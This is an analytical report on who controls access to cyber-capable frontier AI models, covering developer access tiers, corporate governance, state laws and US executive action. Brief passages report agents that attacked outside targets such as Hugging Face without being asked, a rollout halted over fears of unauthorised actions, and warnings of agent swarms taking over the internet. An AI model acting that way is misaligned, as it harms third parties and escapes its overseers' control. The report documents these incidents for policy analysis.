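Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access. All three tiers forbid some activities, including extortion and causing physical damage. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can apply again after seven days. This helps those who have found better evidence, but it is not an appeal to a different reviewer.

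In six months, Anthropic went from choosing about 50 organisations itself to accepting applications from any independent researcher with a paid account. These researchers get a more restricted version than Glasswing members do, but they know what to submit when they apply.

### OpenAI's trusted access and Daybreak

OpenAI let individuals apply earlier, through a pilot it started in February. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes the pilot as based on identity and trust. The company also offered defenders $10 million in API credits. Individuals could pass an automated identity check so that models would refuse their security work less often, and a limited set of organisations got more permissive models. OpenAI later added tiers for people who could show that they worked in cyber defence. Those in the highest tiers received GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained further for security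 tasks.

OpenAI relaxes the safeguards on its general models for approved users and also builds separate models for security, whereas Anthropic's Mythos models are its general models with fewer filters.

The programme took its present form on 10 August, a month after the limited preview of GPT-5.6 ended. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, along with a new security model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had complained that frontier models refused too many of their requests. Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malicious software and checking patches. Red adds penetration testing and writing exploits to prove that a flaw is real. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* advises most companies to start with Blue.

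An individual who wants Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan and verify their identity. They also need a hardware security key, a small physical device that confirms a sign-in, and OpenAI turns off password sign-in for their account. This makes it harder for a criminal to gain access to the model by stealing a defender's password. Existing individual users had until 1 October to meet these requirements. Only organisations can apply for Red, although a few individuals may have it as an exception.

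Approved users still get the standard safeguards until they or their administrators switch Daybreak on. They may not resell the access or build it into a product for customers, and a paid contract with OpenAI does not guarantee approval.

| Programme and tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws |
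| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure to test it |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | GPT-5.6-Cyber, and fewer refusals on the general models, including Astra |
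| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with separate approval | GPT-6 Cyber |

Blue members have the same safeguards as the general public on OpenAI's newest models (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra). Only Red members get relaxed safeguards on them. A hospital's security team in Blue can therefore use Astra, but the model may refuse work that the older GPT-6 Sol would do.

### Which conditions the developers published

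By October, Anthropic was telling security teams in some detail what they needed to gain access. It also gave notice of changes, such as Defense Access requiring stronger, phishing-resistant sign-in methods from 15 December. OpenAI publishes exact account requirements for individuals, but its decision also depends on broader factors, such as an applicant's ability to strengthen the "cybersecurity ecosystem". Two similar applicants could therefore not easily predict whether both would be accepted.

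Anthropic and OpenAI have been less clear about how they chose their earliest partners and what has to happen before a model reaches more people. Anthropic described the kinds of organisation it wanted for Glasswing, but not how it would choose among them. In its June announcement, it said new partners had to meet its security requirements but did not specify them. OpenAI says it is working on relaxed safeguards for Blue members who use Astra, but has given no date or criteria for introducing them.

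In April, Anthropic publicly made better safeguards a condition of general release, but it did not say how well they had to work. It planned to try the new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model before applying them to a Mythos-class one. The company seems to have followed that plan, since Opus 4.6 had no filters that blocked cyber requests, while security professionals could later apply for reduced safeguards on Opus 4.7.

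That omission mattered in June. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had yet to develop safeguards strong enough for general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. On 9 June, it released Fable 5 and called the safeguards robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how far the company had moved in less than three months, but the change within a week is more striking. Testing may have finished in those seven days, or the first announcement may have been out of date when it appeared. Without a published standard, outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards had met it or the company had lowered it.

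Anthropic could have set a clearer standard without helping attackers much. On launch day it published the result of its 1,000-hour search for jailbreaks, and it could have announced in April that a model would need to withstand such a search. If it then learned of a new kind of attack and needed to tighten the standard, it could have done so openly and explained why.

### The November pause on general release

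On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in an essay that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had found that its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. The pause would last until the classifiers improved, and had already delayed some launches.

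In the same essay, Amodei announced another delay, separate from this pause on general release. Anthropic moved the early training of its next model back six weeks, from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause on general release has no such date. Johnson's article mistakenly treats the two as a single six-week delay to a model's release. Amodei also mentioned a third delay, in which Anthropic limited its own employees' use of a frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

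The pause is consistent with Anthropic's judgment in June that Fable 5's filters were robust enough, since a more capable model can do more damage when a filter fails. But it means the company has to judge its filters again for each new generation. In his statement, Amodei did not name the delayed models or say what standard the classifiers had to reach, so customers are in much the same position as in April.

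Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues for bearing such costs because a company can show that responsible practices are workable and so push its competitors to adopt them. OpenAI had also delayed Astra in August after the model reached critical hacking ability in safety tests, Axios reported. On 28 September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The worry was that the model might take actions nobody had authorised. Checking users' identities does little to reduce that risk, because a model can misbehave while working for an honest customer.

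## What developers' control rests on and whom they answer to

No statute authorizes Anthropic or OpenAI to decide which hospital gets a frontier model first, so any right they have to decide must rest on other grounds. Developers can point out that they own the model, know more about it than outsiders do, may have to pay for the harm it causes, and have published safety rules for themselves.

### Grounds for a right to decide

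Anthropic paid to train Claude, and American law generally lets a business choose its customers, provided it does not reject them for reasons such as race or religion. That is enough to justify keeping a dangerous model off the market. But the same freedom lets Anthropic serve one hospital and reject another just like it, without explaining itself to either. Unlike customers who sign a contract, the rejected hospital has not agreed to the developer's terms. Ownership also becomes a weaker argument the harder the product is to do without. Once attackers have models as good as Mythos, a defender without one is much like the smaller banks in Weber's example, which had to accept a large bank's terms.

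Knowledge of the model is a better argument for authority in Raz's sense. Anthropic's staff trained and tested the model and watch how people use it, so they can usually judge better than a hospital whether a filter will work. They may still not judge it well. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) quotes Amodei's admission that Anthropic understands only a tiny fraction of what happens inside its models. The admission comes from Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which also discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents, without being asked to, attacked outside targets including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents. Anthropic's expertise also does not extend to hospitals: it can measure how well Mythos finds flaws, but a hospital knows better which of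 its machines it cannot do without.

Under American tort law, people can sue a company whose carelessness injures them. Someone who will have to pay for an accident can fairly claim a say in preventing it. Amodei wants companies to remain liable even if they comply with future AI laws, and the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees. But liability works poorly when the damage is more than a company can pay. Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of misbehaving agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

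Liability law also gives developers a reason to be careful about releasing a model, but hardly any reason to be fair about who gets it. If criminals use a released model to break into a hospital, the hospital may be able to sue the developer. If they break in through a flaw that the hospital could have found with a model it couldn't get, it probably has no case, because courts seldom hold a business liable for declining to sell.

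Outsiders can hold a company to its published safety policy. Anthropic pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later released similar policies, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. A company that breaks its own rules fails Buchanan and Keohane's test of integrity. But the company writes the policy, judges whether it has complied, and can rewrite it. These policies also address when a model is too dangerous to release, so they are little help in choosing between two hospitals for access.

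### Boards, shareholders and trustees

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company reached a valuation of $2 trillion that day and later settled at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News. The new shareholders got very little control for their money. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes five classes of shares:

| Class | Intended holder | Voting rights |
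|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One vote per share |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on limited matters |
| F | A company controlled by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general shareholder matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires them |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |

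Each founder also owns Class A shares that carry another 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so the seven together have about 61%. A shareholder who thinks that Anthropic is holding back a profitable model can complain or sell, but cannot outvote the founders. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the company warned investors in its filing that its structure could lead to decisions that hurt its financial performance. This arrangement protects the founders' bad decisions, as well as their cautious ones, from investors who want quick sales.

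Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Those affected arguably include a hospital that loses access to its models. But under Delaware law, which governs the company, only shareholders can sue over how the directors balance these interests.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is better placed to question management because its trustees have no financial interest in the company. They are supposed to have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, an Anthropic spokesperson said in 2023 in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. It elected only one of five directors then, but it can now elect a majority, so it could install directors who would replace Amodei. That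 is a serious power, but it is poorly suited to correcting an early-access list. The trustees choose directors, and they have no stated power to overturn a refusal of access or hear a hospital's complaint.

The Trust's power over the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq stock exchange rules, which exempts it from an ordinary check, the requirement to have an independent nominating committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on that committee. The members of the board's separate safety and risk committee are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

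OpenAI's history shows that a board's formal powers can be weak in practice. The company's directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits, which was meant to let them put safety first. In November 2023, they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned five days later after a campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, and two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts.

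OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the business and can remove them, and the foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) treated Anthropic's public-benefit duty as more important than OpenAI's foundation. That seems wrong on paper, since the power to stop a release is more direct than any power Anthropic's Trust has. But after 2023, it is fair to doubt whether the foundation would use it against the wishes of investors and staff.

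### Staff and customers

Employees are hard to replace and often learn of problems before outsiders do, as OpenAI's researchers did with GPT-6.1 Astra. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying the industry was gambling with people's lives. Within days, Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown. In Infobae's view, the essay repeated Coxon's diagnosis point by point, though Amodei did not name Coxon and gave other reasons for writing it.

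Staff can also put pressure on their employer's competitors. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few candidates mention it. But employees are more likely to notice a dangerous release than an unfair refusal. Many also own shares, as OpenAI's staff did when they helped reverse the board's decision.

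Customers can punish a developer by leaving. During OpenAI's crisis in 2023, companies that had built their products entirely on GPT-4 looked for a second supplier, TheWrap reported. Customers who need the strongest models have less choice because two American companies dominate the frontier, as the writer Alberto observes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Customers who do apply pressure may want fewer restrictions, as did the defenders who complained to OpenAI about refusals. A hospital that never got access cannot apply pressure by leaving.

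### State transparency laws and older federal law

California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must also tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who report dangers. The state's attorney general can seek penalties for violations, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework, but the maximum of $1 million per violation is trivial for a company worth more than $1 trillion.

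What a company puts in its framework determines which of its promises the state can enforce. Anthropic wrote a document for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Thezvi takes this as evidence that the company will submit one document for the law and use another for its real decisions. It may also be ordinary legal caution, since a company that could be fined for missing an ambitious goal has a reason to leave it out. Either way, customers could be relying on promises that the state cannot enforce.

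New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and repeat violations can cost them up to $3 million. Both laws concern catastrophic risk, and neither requires a developer to publish how it chooses its first users or to offer an appeal to those it rejects.

The federal government may try to strike down laws of this kind. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to FedScoop's *Trump signs executive order curbing state regulation of AI*. He also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. OpenAI has since proposed writing recent and pending state laws into federal law. Khan (2026) analyses this idea, called "reverse federalism",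 in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

Older federal laws offer rejected applicants little more. Consumer-protection law forbids deception, so the Federal Trade Commission could pursue a developer that advertised safeguards it did not have, but a hospital that was honestly refused access would have no such complaint. Competition law usually lets a company refuse customers on its own but forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict supply. Two developers therefore take less legal risk by keeping separate, unexplained early-access lists than by agreeing on common rules for who gets access first. Amodei called some forms of coordination between companies "legally challenging", and Infobae reports that they would need an antitrust exemption from the government.

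### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with the leaders of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports by Semafor and Politico that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the idea and circulated a draft. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch where the signatories agreed to the accord, but neither company signed it.

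The companies committed to four layers of controls and audits, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
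3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. According to the White House statement quoted by The Standard, they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same date to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the audits have no deadline.

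Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Business Standard notes that it also doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method. Each company can hire its own auditor, so one may face a much tougher inspection than another, and outsiders would struggle to compare the results. The auditor can question the company and judge its answers, but a committee of the company's own board decides the consequences. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued in WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

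*Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to work with independent evaluators before the accord. Anthropic's promise was more specific than the accord. Amodei said that outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, would get access comparable to that of employees and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was embarrassing. Thezvi writes that in practice developers have not given evaluators everything this implied, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Amodei proposed these evaluators to check safety practices, but people with that much access could also check whether Anthropic treats similar applicants alike.

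### Commercial interests in early access

Four of Project Glasswing's eleven launch partners had invested in Anthropic or agreed to do so. Amazon and Google had provided most of the $7 billion Anthropic raised in the year to mid-2024, according to TIME. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) reports that in November 2025, five months before the programme began, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. When Microsoft became a launch partner, it was also a prospective investor in Anthropic, a major supplier to it and a distributor of the model.

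Still, someone with no financial interest in Anthropic might have chosen the same four companies. A serious flaw in Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services could affect an enormous number of people, and much of the world's AI runs on Nvidia's chips. Anthropic would also have had a commercial reason to keep its best model away from Google, which is a competitor. The shares Anthropic created for strategic partners carry almost no voting rights, although a company that supplies $30 billion of computing can have influence without a vote.

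Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic favoured its investors, because it has not published its selection criteria. To test for favouritism, they would need to compare the investors that were given access with similar companies that had no stake and were not. A much larger group joined in June, which makes favouritism a less likely explanation for the programme as a whole, but by then the first partners had already had the model for eight weeks.

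Critics also suspect that developers use warnings of danger as marketing. A company that says its model is too good at hacking for general release is also telling security departments that the model works. Alberto mentions that Amodei's September essay could be read as a marketing ploy ahead of the flotation, but takes it at face value. Albergotti (2026) suggests in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions on a race to build the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. Anthropic's founders had money at stake. Each sold about 3.4 million shares in the flotation and kept around 240 million, although they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity.

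A developer's warning about its model can help sales and still be true. Outsiders could check some of Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview, since the maintainers of OpenBSD and FFmpeg fixed flaws the model had found. A developer's motive for a warning is harder to check, and the best evidence about it is what developers have given up.

Amodei says that Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. The strongest example is from 2022, when Anthropic finished training the first Claude but kept testing it internally instead of releasing it, because Amodei wanted to avoid starting a race. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and a race began anyway. The decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, according to TIME. Anthropic then had about 50 employees and was years away from going public, so publicity is a poor explanation for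 holding Claude back. Amodei later said he suspected that the decision had been right but that this was "not totally clear-cut".

The delays in 2026 are evidence too, though weaker. Amodei called Anthropic's recent delays costly and announced them eleven days after the company's flotation, too late to raise the price at which it sold its shares. They also partly answer Infobae's complaint in September that Anthropic had promised to let evaluators in but not to slow down alone. OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks before giving the model to a limited group, The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reported, and OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-September. Without figures for lost sales, it is hard to tell how much either company gave up.

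These delays make it harder to dismiss the warnings as advertising. But they do not show that developers choose their first users fairly, because a company can lose money by waiting and still favour its investors when it releases the model. Amodei wrote in his November essay, quoted by thezvi, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

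## Government control by request

In government control by request, officials ask a developer to limit access to a model but don't issue a binding order, so the developer still formally makes the decision. The US government has influenced the release of frontier models mostly in this way since June. The main public document about this arrangement is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June.

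### What Executive Order 14409 provides

An executive order directs federal agencies and can bind private companies only where a law gives the president that power. Just Security, an online law journal, points out that Executive Order 14409 invokes no existing statute, so it could not lawfully have required developers to get permission before releasing a model. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's client note, says the order relies on incentives to take part and does not require government approval for public release.

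Section 3 of the order, whose text is on the White House website, covers the release of models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a test of models' hacking skills and design a voluntary framework for working with developers.

Section 3(a) makes the test for covered frontier models classified. The NSA director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to qualify. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria, although it usually can when federal agencies set standards. Some secrecy makes sense, since a developer that knew the exact test could train a model to score just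 below the threshold. But the test measures only cyber skills, so under the order's text, a model that could help someone design a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

Under Section 3(b), the framework should let developers ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. The order gives the NSA no way to demand a model, so designation before release depends on the developer volunteering it.

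Developers can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". The period runs up to that planned release, although news reports, including AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), often describe it as 30 days before public release. A developer could give the government a model on 1 March, trusted partners on 31 March and everyone else in July without departing from the order. The 30-day limit therefore does not limit how long a hospital that is not a trusted partner waits for the model.

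Finally, developers can work with the government to select those partners, in order to "promote secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Nearly any technology company could claim to promote secure innovation, and the order does not list criteria, set out an application process or specify who prevails if a developer and the government disagree.

Section 2(c) of the order directs CISA to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get access to security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". These organisations have mostly had to wait for access, and the section does not guarantee any of them a place among the trusted partners. Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a rural hospital that got nothing could not sue under it.

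Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for AI models. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to cut off users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the administration's actions a stark contradiction of this clause. The actions fit poorly with the clause's spirit, but section 3(c) limits only section 3. Section 5(a) preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and the department relied on those powers. A developer could not safely read section 3(c) as a promise that the government would never stop a release.

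### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

The first major request came before the framework existed. Shortly before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed officials its plans and the model's capabilities, and the officials asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened the model only to selected organisations, through its API and its coding tool, Codex. In a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had been planning an open launch.

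According to AsiaOne, about 20 customers had approval to use the model, and OpenAI did not name them. Accounts differ on how much say the government had over the list. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government about the partners' participation, which could mean that it chose them and informed officials afterwards. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government was approving access customer by customer, which would have given officials a veto over each one.

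OpenAI complied, but said in the same announcement that such an arrangement should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI accepted the restriction because it thought this was the surest way to a wider release within weeks, and it was working with the administration on a process that both could use again.

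OpenAI also gives its own reason for releasing the model in phases in the announcement. The company says GPT-5.6 was a large step up in capability and that it could not foresee every way people might combine the model with other tools. This makes it harder to tell how much of the caution came from the government. Still, if OpenAI had planned an open launch, as Altman wrote, the government's request changed who could use the model on the first day.

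OpenAI did not explain in its announcement why officials made the request. In its own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a complete working attack without help. Government testers may have found something more worrying and had good reason not to publish it, but a security team left off the list could not tell whether that had happened.

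Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on emerging technology, told Politico that the process for approving models was opaque and "almost vibes-based", PYMNTS reports. He blamed officials who had dismissed the risks and so never hired the experts needed to assess them. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected in a statement quoted by AsiaOne that officials were deciding company by company who got access, with no law, process or oversight.

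The preview ended on 9 July. The day before, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, and the Center for American Progress takes this as proof that public release now required the government's approval. That may be reading too much into a journalist's phrase, since a company that had agreed to wait for some tests might describe their completion the same way. But OpenAI had told customers only that wider access would come "in the coming weeks", and apparently could not give a date until officials were satisfied.

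### Who chooses the trusted partners

*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 17 July 2026) reported that officials were choosing who could use new models. One source expected future rollouts to require explicit government approval of each partner. The report connected this change to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the administration launched that week to work with private companies to find and fix software flaws. A person familiar with the plans said that the clearinghouse would let the White House decide which companies got new models.

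That would go well beyond the executive order. Section 2(d) directs the clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, but does not mention choosing who may use a model. Under Section 3(b), developers and the government select trusted partners together, which is different from requiring the government's approval.

A White House official denied the account, telling CNBC that the White House does not approve releases, that companies are free to decline any testing or meetings, and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement three weeks earlier about limiting GPT-5.6 at the government's request, unless the official meant only that no law had compelled OpenAI to agree.

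Later events suggest that the government's control was narrower than CNBC's sources expected. CNBC's report cast doubt on the future of Project Glasswing and Daybreak, but the companies behind them later widened access to their security models. The US government takes part in reviewing applications for only one of Anthropic's three tiers, Specialized Access. Officials may have more say over who gets a model in its first days than over who can apply for it later.

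Organisations that wanted to become trusted partners had little guidance. In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that it was unclear who would qualify, or whether foreign governments could. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described confusion about the programme outside the administration, and suggested that membership might be among the most sought-after in corporate America.

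The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example of the danger. Under secret rules, an administration could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee, and the public might never know. Published criteria would make such a choice much easier to spot, because the excluded committee could show that it met them.

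The denial also leaves rejected organisations with no one to question. A hospital that asked OpenAI in June why it could not use GPT-5.6 would have learned that the government had requested a limited preview. If it had then asked the White House, it would presumably have heard that the decision was entirely OpenAI's. This is a two-party case of Bovens's problem of many hands, in which responsibility is hard to assign because more than one party contributed to the outcome.

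### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, according to a White House official in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, the White House went through the text with invited companies. They included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

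Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* reports that the White House did not let anyone scan or photograph the framework document, so the companies had to rely largely on memory. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had access to it.

What outsiders know about its contents comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Several news articles agree on the main points, but they may have relied on some of the same people. The most detailed account is Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, which allows a rough comparison with the order:

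| Matter | Executive Order 14409 | The framework, according to unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold of cyber capability | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks |
| When developers submit a model | During development, to find out whether it is covered | As close to public release as possible |
| Who reviews it | The NSA director decides whether it is covered | Various officials, not a single office |
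| Security during the review | Protections to be worked out | High-security storage, detailed access logs, limits on employees' access |
| Trusted partners | Developers and the government select them together | Unclear |

The sources said the framework defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk". One of them told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies they would know a new frontier model when they made one. That may work for OpenAI, which can call an official and ask, but a smaller company that has never dealt with the NSA would have to guess. The framework also leaves out open-weight models, and reportedly states that nothing in it restricts them after release.

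Asking for nearly finished models lets officials test something close to what customers will use. But models can do damage before they are finished. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, and Nolan (2026) notes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that an unreleased model was partly responsible. A review that began just before launch would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

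The limits on employees' access could help with this problem. Nolan interprets them as allowing a developer's own staff only restricted use of a model while the government reviews it. Companies often use new models internally long before selling them, and many earlier proposals for AI oversight did not cover internal use. However, the limits would last at most 30 days.

The framework also has no process for companies to publicly report incidents that a model causes before its release, according to Axios' sources. Hugging Face would have had to discover the break-in itself or rely on OpenAI to disclose it. Officials might still learn of incidents privately, but customers and other possible targets would not.

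### Why the White House kept it secret

The order classifies the cyber test but not the framework. Asked about this, the White House official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily broadcast something to everyone just because it was unclassified. The official was right that the order does not require publication, but this does not explain what harm publication would do. Forlini could not establish whether the administration was protecting national security, avoiding comments from outside experts or acting for some other reason.

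Parts of such a framework should probably stay secret, because knowing where the government stores an unreleased model or how it logs access could help someone steal it. But that risk is a poor reason to conceal who qualifies as a trusted partner or which office a developer should contact.

On 9 September, 28 organisations drew much the same distinction in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They accepted that the government might need to withhold parts of the framework but asked it to publish the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argued that Congress also needed to see the framework because it was considering its own AI laws. The signatories included groups that rarely agree on regulation, such as Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government, and the consumer group Public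 Citizen.

The letter warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, cites a Semafor report that the White House had generally excluded such developers from its discussions. Forlini's sources, however, saw some smaller companies at the August meeting. Still, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been able to suggest changes to a draft, while companies that were not invited could not read even the final version.

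Smaller developers also worried, according to Nolan, that customers might come to prefer closed models because the government had reviewed them, even if the review was never meant as an endorsement. Companies that publish their weights were unsure whether they could submit a model. Others saw an advantage in being left out, because they would face fewer obstacles in catching up with the leaders. Neither side could be sure it was right without seeing the text.

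Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that also signed the letter, told Nolan that the administration seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. Thierer called it a "de facto licensing regime". Critics who want less regulation and critics who want more both objected to the secrecy, which prevents companies from planning around the rules and the public from knowing whether the rules protect it.

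### How the process treated GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first prominent test of the finished framework. OpenAI slowed the model's development in August because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. A White House official said the company had voluntarily informed the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that by 1 September the company had concluded that Astra met the critical threshold, meaning that with the right tools the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

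OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of business customers on 3 September, after the government's review. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports that OpenAI expected to offer the model within days to paying ChatGPT users, for whom it would refuse advanced security tasks. The company gave a shortage of computing capacity as one reason for the limited release. It had attributed GPT-5.6's limited release to a government request, but did not do so for Astra.

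The government publicly asked for a restriction on a model that OpenAI rated below its critical level, but not on Astra, which OpenAI rated above it. This may mean the process had improved. OpenAI had slowed Astra down and added safeguards before anyone asked, so officials may have had nothing left to request. Officials may also have made requests in private, in which case outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI was acting on a request or on its own decision.

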